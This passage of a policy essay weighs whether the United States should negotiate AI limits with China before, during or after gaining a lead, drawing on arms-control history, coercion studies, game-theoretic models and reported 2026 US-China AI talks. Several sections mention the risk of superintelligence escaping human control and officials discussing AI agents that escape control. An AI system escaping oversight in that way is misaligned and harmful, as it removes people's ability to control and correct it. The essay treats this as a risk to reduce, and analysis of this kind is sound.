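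Aschenbrenner treats the arms control of the 1980s as an example of a stable agreement. Each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. This is a fair description, but the stability came from a rough equality that his own plan is meant to end.

### What became of the promises

A rival that looks at the American record will also ask what happened to earlier agreements, such as those with Russia, once the other side had grown weaker. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought disarmament and stability in these negotiations, but also an advantage over the Soviet Union.

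The treaty remained in force for ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw so that it could build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia's economy was then a small fraction of the American one. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

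The United States broke no rule, because the treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice. It had also kept the agreement for thirty years, including a decade in which Russia could have done little about a withdrawal. A Chinese strategist could still find it discouraging that Washington accepted limits on missile defence when it faced an equal and dropped them when it no longer did.

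Libya fared worse. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its programmes to build nuclear and chemical weapons. Aircraft carried its nuclear equipment to the United States within weeks. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, and an armed rebellion began. In March the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and others began air strikes. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

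Libya had received better relations and trade in 2003, but no treaty guaranteed its government's survival. The countries that attacked it could say they were responding to a massacre in progress, and nobody had promised not to intervene in one. Gaddafi's nuclear programme was also far from producing a weapon, so keeping it might not have saved him. But within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade.

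For Beijing, the most relevant part of this story is that between 2003 and 2011 a new president took office in Washington and a revolt began in Libya. A promise of non-interference is easiest to make in calm times, and it would be much harder to keep once the other government was fighting its own people.

Critics remember the ABM Treaty and Libya because they ended badly, so these cases cannot show how often strong states break their word. The United States has kept many promises to much weaker countries in the alliances it built after 1945. But those countries were allies, and China would be judging promises to a rival.

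### Why weak states resist

Sechser, a political scientist, has tried to measure how weaker states respond to powerful ones. His *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) lists 210 occasions on which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it did not. Political scientists call such threats "compellent", as opposed to deterrent threats, which warn another state not to act. The list leaves out demands made during wars, threats against rebel groups, and vague threats with no stated demand. It counts a demand as successful only if the target complied in full.

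Overall, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4%. Stronger challengers did worse.

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
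| Made no show of force | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 26 (40.0%) |
| Was not a democracy | 145 | 61 (42.1%) |

The differences for military spending and nuclear weapons are probably too large to be due to chance, but they do not prove that strength causes failure. These simple comparisons do not account for what the challenger demanded or how much the target cared. The group without a nuclear advantage also includes every threat before 1945, so the nuclear comparison is partly a comparison of two periods. The five years with the most threats in the list were 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan were making demands on their neighbours.

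States also choose when to threaten. A weak state may threaten a stronger one only when it has unusually good reason to expect success, and a strong state may need explicit threats only against its most stubborn opponents, because others concede without them. The list omits those concessions. A critic on the blog Duck of Minerva found the results hard to believe because they imply that military weakness is an asset in coercive diplomacy. Sechser notes that another study, by Beardsley and Asal, found that states with nuclear superiority tended to win crises more often.

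Sechser's explanation for the pattern is that weak states resist because they expect further demands. In *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), he treats the damage that giving in does to a state's reputation as a loss that the challenger can make up for, by demanding less or by offering compensation. As an invented example, suppose a strong state demands a strip of land worth 10 to its neighbour, and refusing would lead to a war in which the neighbour would lose 15. If the neighbour expected no other demands, it would give up the land. But if giving in would invite later demands that would take another 12, the neighbour would lose 22 by conceding, so it does better to fight. The strong state could still get the land peacefully by paying the neighbour more than 7.

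In Sechser's model, military strength makes the challenger likely to underestimate how much its target fears giving in, so it sets this payment too low and meets unexpected resistance.

Sechser illustrates the argument with the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to move the border away from Leningrad and lease a naval base near Helsinki, and he offered Finland about twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. The Soviet Union had about 170 million people and Finland fewer than four million, but Finland refused, partly because its leaders expected more demands to follow. The Soviet army invaded in November and lost several times as many soldiers as the Finns, but Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, lost their independence the following summer.

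The Soviet offer was generous on paper, and a government that trusted Stalin might have accepted it. But the Finns had to judge what he would ask for once his troops were closer to Helsinki. China would have to make a similar judgement about a sweeping American offer, although an American government bound by law and accountable to voters could reasonably expect more trust than Stalin received.

Later work supports the link with future demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examines more than 200 threats and finds that states give in more readily when they do not expect another challenge.

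Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state making a demand has to convince its target both that refusing will bring punishment and that complying will not. Greater power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this argument with a survey experiment that asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Their answers may be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would judge an American promise.

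In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser lists several other explanations that scholars have given for the poor record of powerful states. Allen and Fordham think that powerful states ask for too much, and Haun adds that the United States often demands a change of government or valuable territory. Byman and Waxman blame American reluctance to harm civilians, which opponents exploit. If Haun is right, an offer that left the Chinese government in place would have a better chance than most past American demands.

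Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain proposed in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats fail because, with modern weapons, they require too little sacrifice to show determination. She found that 55% succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser points out that the comparison rests on only 19 cases, eleven of them from the Cold War. When he reclassified three doubtful successes as failures, including a nuclear warning over Korea in 1953 that may never have reached China, the Cold War rate fell to 27%. He thinks the threats against Gaddafi in 2011 failed because President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops, so Gaddafi knew exactly how far the United States would go.

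These studies concern military threats, not generous offers, but an offer is hard to distinguish from a threat when it comes from a state that, in Aschenbrenner's description, could destroy its rival's forces without significant casualties. China would also be an unusual target, since only 36 of the list's 242 challenger-target pairs had a major power as the target. No challenger between 1918 and 2001 had the kind of superiority that Aschenbrenner expects, so a target that could not fight back at all might behave quite differently from Finland.

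### The price of inspection

Arms agreements are rare even between states that would both gain from them. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, and Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so seldom agree to spend less. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. They argue that states don't do this because inspectors would see other things too.

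In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or start an arms race. The first requirement, leaving out the small effect of discounting the future, is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the new weapon in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects the programme in that period, S is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, G is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected punishment, since a state is caught either by monitors or when its weapon appears, and the right side is the expected reward.

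Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 2 and λ is 10%. Monitoring then has to catch the programme a third of the time, or about 65% of the time if faster progress raises λ to 15%. Suppose also that inspections that catch more than half of all cheating would reveal enough about the inspected state's defences to make attacking it worthwhile. A deal is then possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Rapid progress and a very large prize, the two features of AI that make a lead seem so valuable, both raise the amount of inspection that a deal needs.

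Both strong and weak states have worried about what inspectors might learn. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because they would show how short of supplies it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if the "bareness of the cupboard" were revealed, France might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. In a 1951 report, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it thought that only inspections could ensure Soviet compliance. Successful agreements mostly avoided this problem. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear delivery vehicles in 1964 but agreed on similar limits in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count.

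Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case of a weak state facing a dominant one. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter presidential palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as proof that he had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

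The case suggests that a leading state's aims can undermine the inspections an agreement needs. If the leading state also wanted to weaken China's government from within, as Amodei has proposed for autocracies, Chinese officials would have reason to treat its inspectors as spies.

Like battleships, large data centres are hard to hide, so spies and satellites could watch many of them without permission. But like the aircraft factories of the 1930s, they can switch from civilian to military work, because the same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next. Finding out what the chips are being used for would require closer inspection, which might reveal a leader's methods to a rival that wanted to copy them, or show a leader how to sabotage its rival's data centres.

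Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the inspecting and report only whether each side was complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and to keep their secrets. They also doubt that a desire for superiority is by itself an obstacle, since a state that wants to stay ahead should still prefer to do so at the lowest cost. On their account, a front-runner could agree to limits that preserved some of its lead, provided it could check the other side's compliance and would let the other side check its own.

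## Negotiating before, during or after the race

An agreement can reduce only the dangers that remain when the two sides sign it. Suppose that an unrestrained race carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, from a war over data centres or an AI system that nobody can control. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 6% over six months and 21% over two years. If a comfortable lead let the front-runner halve the monthly risk, the two-year figure would be 11%. Waiting for victory therefore makes sense only if an earlier agreement would be unlikely to hold and the leader could keep the race tolerably safe until it won.

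### Why an early agreement might collapse

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks governments will take the risks seriously only once they believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful. By then they will also believe that a country that falls a few months behind could never catch up, which would give each of them a reason to cheat on a treaty.

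Aschenbrenner worries most about "breakout", a secret crash programme by one side while the other keeps its word. If two states have 5,000 nuclear warheads each, 100 secret ones change little. If both have disarmed completely, 100 secret warheads give the cheater a monopoly. He thinks a freeze on AI would resemble complete disarmament, because a few months of hidden work could be decisive. He adds that governments have done badly with climate treaties, though he considers climate change a far easier problem.

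Much depends on how quickly the other side would notice cheating. Suppose both states stop nine months short of superintelligence and one secretly starts again. If inspectors take four months to find the project, the cheater has five months of work left when the other side restarts with nine. If they take two weeks, the cheater's lead is only two weeks. Whether a four-month lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving at that point.

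A late deal avoids this problem only for the leader. A leader that is two years ahead could miss four months of cheating by its rival and still be ahead. But nobody could stop the leader from cheating, and this commitment problem makes the rival distrust the offer.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detection. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, and they say inspection regimes have worked under these conditions in the past. Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control suggests more caution, since inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than they could tell what it was for. Better methods may also reduce the computing a project needs.

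Aschenbrenner limits his claim to the early phase around superintelligence. Two governments that had spent years inspecting each other's data centres would enter that phase with a much shorter detection time. Inspection arrangements take time to build, though, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares slow-moving political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard. He writes that AI models, by contrast, took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If governments begin to discuss inspection only after one side has won, it cannot help them during the race.

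### What winning is worth

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if superintelligence were decisive, a state racing for it would have to avoid an attack by a rival, the loss of control over its own system, and a concentration of power at home. They expect the risk of losing control to be highest if capabilities grow extremely fast, which is also when superintelligence would be decisive. A fast, secret project would also exclude the public, and whoever ran it could gain enough power to escape democratic checks.

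These dangers change the game the two states are playing. Without them, if winning is worth 4 to a state and losing is worth 0, a race between equals is worth 2 to each. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's picture of a tight race.

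Now suppose a state has an 80% chance of surviving each of the three dangers, and that failing at any of them leaves it with nothing. It has a 51% chance of surviving all three, so winning is worth about 2 and a race between equals about 1. Holding back together is still worth 3. Each state then wants to hold back if the other will, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. With these figures, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 52% chance that the other will too. Inspections would only have to convince each state that the other is slightly more likely than not to hold back.

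The result depends on which dangers a government counts. If a ruler welcomed more power at home instead of counting it as a danger, winning would be worth about 2.6, and the ruler would need to be 74% sure that the other side would also hold back. If the ruler also thought nobody would dare to attack, winning would be worth 3.2, which is more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so they answer Americans who want to race out of fear of China, but their argument is weaker against anyone who wants supremacy for its own sake.

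Tegmark's argument rests almost entirely on the risk of losing control of AGI. If the United States fights China in a race to AGI, he writes in *The Hopium Wars*, "the only winners will be machines". If he is right, a secret breakout would gain the cheater nothing, and a treaty would need little enforcement. Governments could adopt the national safety standards he proposes at once, without waiting for one country to take the lead or for the two to reach a deal. But a government that thought it could control AGI would still be tempted to build it, so his approach works only if both governments come to share his fear before an accident persuades them.

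### Before Beijing mobilises

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) think that the victory Aschenbrenner is waiting for will not come. They argue that powerful AI takes large-scale computing and skilled engineers. China already has the engineers, and Washington can delay China's access to computing power but not prevent it. Ten times as much computing power also gives far less than ten times the performance. They expect China to have very powerful AI eventually, even if it stays behind the United States.

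Brundage and Werner see a "current policy window" that will close when Beijing turns its full industrial base towards AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI threatened the Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Trying to secure a decisive lead could therefore provoke a mobilisation that puts the lead out of reach. Brundage and Werner want Washington to keep competing while assuring Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government. They suggest that each side track the other's use of computing power to verify its promises. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

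Eighteen months later, China was still in the contest, as forecast, with its developers only months behind. The argument about diminishing returns is weaker, because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research and so widen a lead. China would also need advanced chips to fill a ten-gigawatt data centre, and in 2026 it could not make enough of them.

### Insurance against losing

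An early deal also lets each side insure itself against losing, if both sides promise to share should they win. This benefit depends on neither side knowing who will win, so it disappears as the winner becomes clear.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and, without an agreement, the winner would keep all of it. Suppose also that the value of a share to a government rises with the square root of its size, because the first gains protect the government's security and later ones add comfort. A quarter of the prize is then half as good as the whole, so a 50% chance of the whole prize is only as good as a guaranteed 25. Two equal rivals would each accept any guaranteed share above 25, which leaves 50 to divide between them. The table shows how that surplus shrinks as the leader becomes more likely to win.

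| Leader's chance of winning | Least certain share the leader accepts | Least certain share the rival accepts | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would still gain from such a deal. If it waited for certainty, it would accept a 20% chance of ending up with nothing. Once it had won, it might share out of kindness or fear of sabotage, but no longer to protect itself against losing the race.

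A deal is still possible if the two sides disagree somewhat about the odds. If the United States put its chance of winning at 80% and China put its own at 50%, they would want at least 64 and 25 of the 100 at stake, leaving 11 to bargain over. If the United States put its chance at 95%, they would want more than 115 between them and no deal would be possible. An overconfident front-runner would see no need to insure against losing.

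The winner would have to make its concessions when it had least reason to, and by then only measures such as limits built into chips could still bind it. The model also assumes that states dislike gambles of this size, but a government that expected to lose badly under any agreement might prefer the gamble.

### A pause that serves both sides

When two rivals are level, a short sprint could decide the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, with ruinous results for both. A pause removes that risk without ending the contest, so the state that was ahead is still more likely to build superintelligence first, and to do so safely.

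A state does better to pause, provided the other pauses too, when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

C is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a safe victory is good. P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is the chance that racing ends safely, here 0.85. W is how much the loser misses out on, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). B, the speed gained by racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the other state races, s × (e^B − 1) replaces (1 − e^(−B)) in the condition.

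For W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the table gives the smallest harm from losing control at which each state would pause.

| | Either state in an even race | Leader with an 80% chance | Rival with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other state pauses | 0.76 | Any cost | 1.81 |
| If the other state races | 2.16 | 0.27 | 4.06 |

In an even race, a mutual pause can hold if each state trusts the other and both think that losing control would be at least about three-quarters as bad as winning would be good. If one state pulls ahead, it becomes eager to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The rival becomes reluctant, because a pause would leave it in the losing position. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when the leader pauses and the rival races. With these figures, this happens whenever losing control would be between 0.27 and 1.81 times as bad as winning would be good. A lead therefore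 makes a mutual pause harder to reach here, except when both sides fear disaster so much that they would pause in any case.

Sharing the gains would make the rival more willing to pause. If the loser could count on 30% of what the winner gets, W would fall to 0.7, and the rival would pause at a cost of 0.97 instead of 1.81. Uncertainty also makes the sides more willing to pause. If σ were 0.1, so that both sides knew better what it takes to win, the corresponding cost in an even race would rise from 0.76 to 1.59. This result is the closest formal support for the insurance argument, although the model's uncertainty is about the technology as well as who will win.

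In this simple model, each state chooses once and the game ends when somebody succeeds. It leaves out the case that worries Aschenbrenner, in which a state pauses in public while racing in secret. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers. They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. None of this shows how Trump or Xi weighs the risk. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

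### Spending part of the lead

A front-runner could also slow down before it has won, or "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if a leader with an 80% chance of winning pauses alone, that chance falls to 65%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 5%, because the careful state still usually finishes first. The leader gets some safety without an agreement, and the remaining risk comes from a rival that has no reason to slow down.

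Amodei took up this idea in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Amodei had been generally sceptical of international cooperation in January, so including it was a change of emphasis. But he still thought democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

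On this view, a lead gives the United States time to slow down. With a lead of seven months, a six-month pause would leave one month if China kept up its pace. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they might slow down too. If their progress halved, the pause would use up only three months of the lead. Either way, Washington has a reason to tighten chip controls, because tighter controls would let it slow down for longer. Beijing could reasonably see a pause on those terms as a way for the United States to win more safely.

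The leader would also have to bind itself, for example by accepting inspectors or placing some of its chips abroad. In the figures above, if a rival thinks losing control would be as bad as victory would be good, the leader cannot persuade it by slowing down alone, but can by also binding itself to share 30% of the benefits. The leader has selfish reasons to offer this, because at this stage it still fears sabotage and might still lose.

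The next table compares the three moments on the four points that decide whether a deal would reduce the danger.

| | Before anyone is close | While one side leads but could lose | After one side has won |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side can offer | Its own restraint and a share of an unknown prize | The leader can offer time, access and limits on itself, and the rival its own restraint and no sabotage | The leader can offer almost anything, and the rival little more than acceptance |
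| Whether anyone can enforce promises | Each side can punish a breach by racing again | The rival can still do damage, though less each month | The leader can enforce the rival's promises, but nobody can enforce the leader's |
| Temptation to cheat | Low while a decisive system is years away, then rising quickly | High for both, especially if the lead is narrow | Low for the rival, which cannot catch up, and high for the leader |
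| Danger already run | Little | Part of the risk of accident, sabotage and war | All the risk of the race, leaving the spread of weapons and domination by the winner |

Waiting until after the race is the best way to limit cheating by the rival, but the worst way to limit cheating by the leader or to avoid the dangers of the race, which both sides have already run. An early deal is easiest to keep while a decisive system is still far away, when governments have the least reason to think they need a deal. Negotiating during the race is hardest, but it is the only time when the leader has much to give and the rival can still respond to a broken promise.

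### The talks of 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI before either had won the race. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the two meetings, along with a tariff framework and a longer trade truce.

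Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue shortly before the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

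On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text referred to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text referred to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the American document did not explain which agencies would run the channel or what would count as an incident.

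Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very hard for inspectors, since the same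 drone can fly with or without a person's approval.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China, reversing his earlier position, but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The September agreement had promised another session of the dialogue by November, but neither KJZZ's nor VOA's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

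### The lead or the incidents

American officials gave the lead some of the credit. Trump said the United States had entered the trip from a position of "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent called China "probably many years behind" in chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), asked for closer coordination on AI safety.

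However, the lead was not large enough to do what Aschenbrenner expects of it. Chris McGuire, a technology and China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has no reason to accept the terms of a country that has lost. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that this belief also helps to keep the peace, because they hold that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, cannot see the project, or think they can still win.

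Shared fears explain the content of the September agreement better than American strength does. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed both AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. The channel they created deals with incidents. The agreement also came after weeks of growing calls in the United States for stricter rules. By November, technology outages there had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and he said the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". The published terms apply equally to both countries. If American strength had shaped them, China would probably have accepted some limit that the United States did not.

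Incidents do not always push governments towards cooperation. Bessent blamed AI cyberattacks on Chinese models and concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", so he was unlikely to give up much of the lead for safety.

Trade is another explanation. Both presidents wanted to extend a truce on tariffs, and a dialogue on AI was easy to add to a larger package. Brundage and Werner had predicted in 2025 that Trump's liking for deals might create an opening of this kind. An incident channel does not require either side to slow down and gives neither a reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout therefore does not apply to this sort of early agreement, which would do little to stop a race.

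The November chip rules may provide better evidence. If they widen the gap and China then accepts limits it refused in 2026, advocates of a lead will have a case in their favour. If the next concessions follow an accident or a major cyberattack while the gap stays the same, fear of a common danger will seem the more likely cause.
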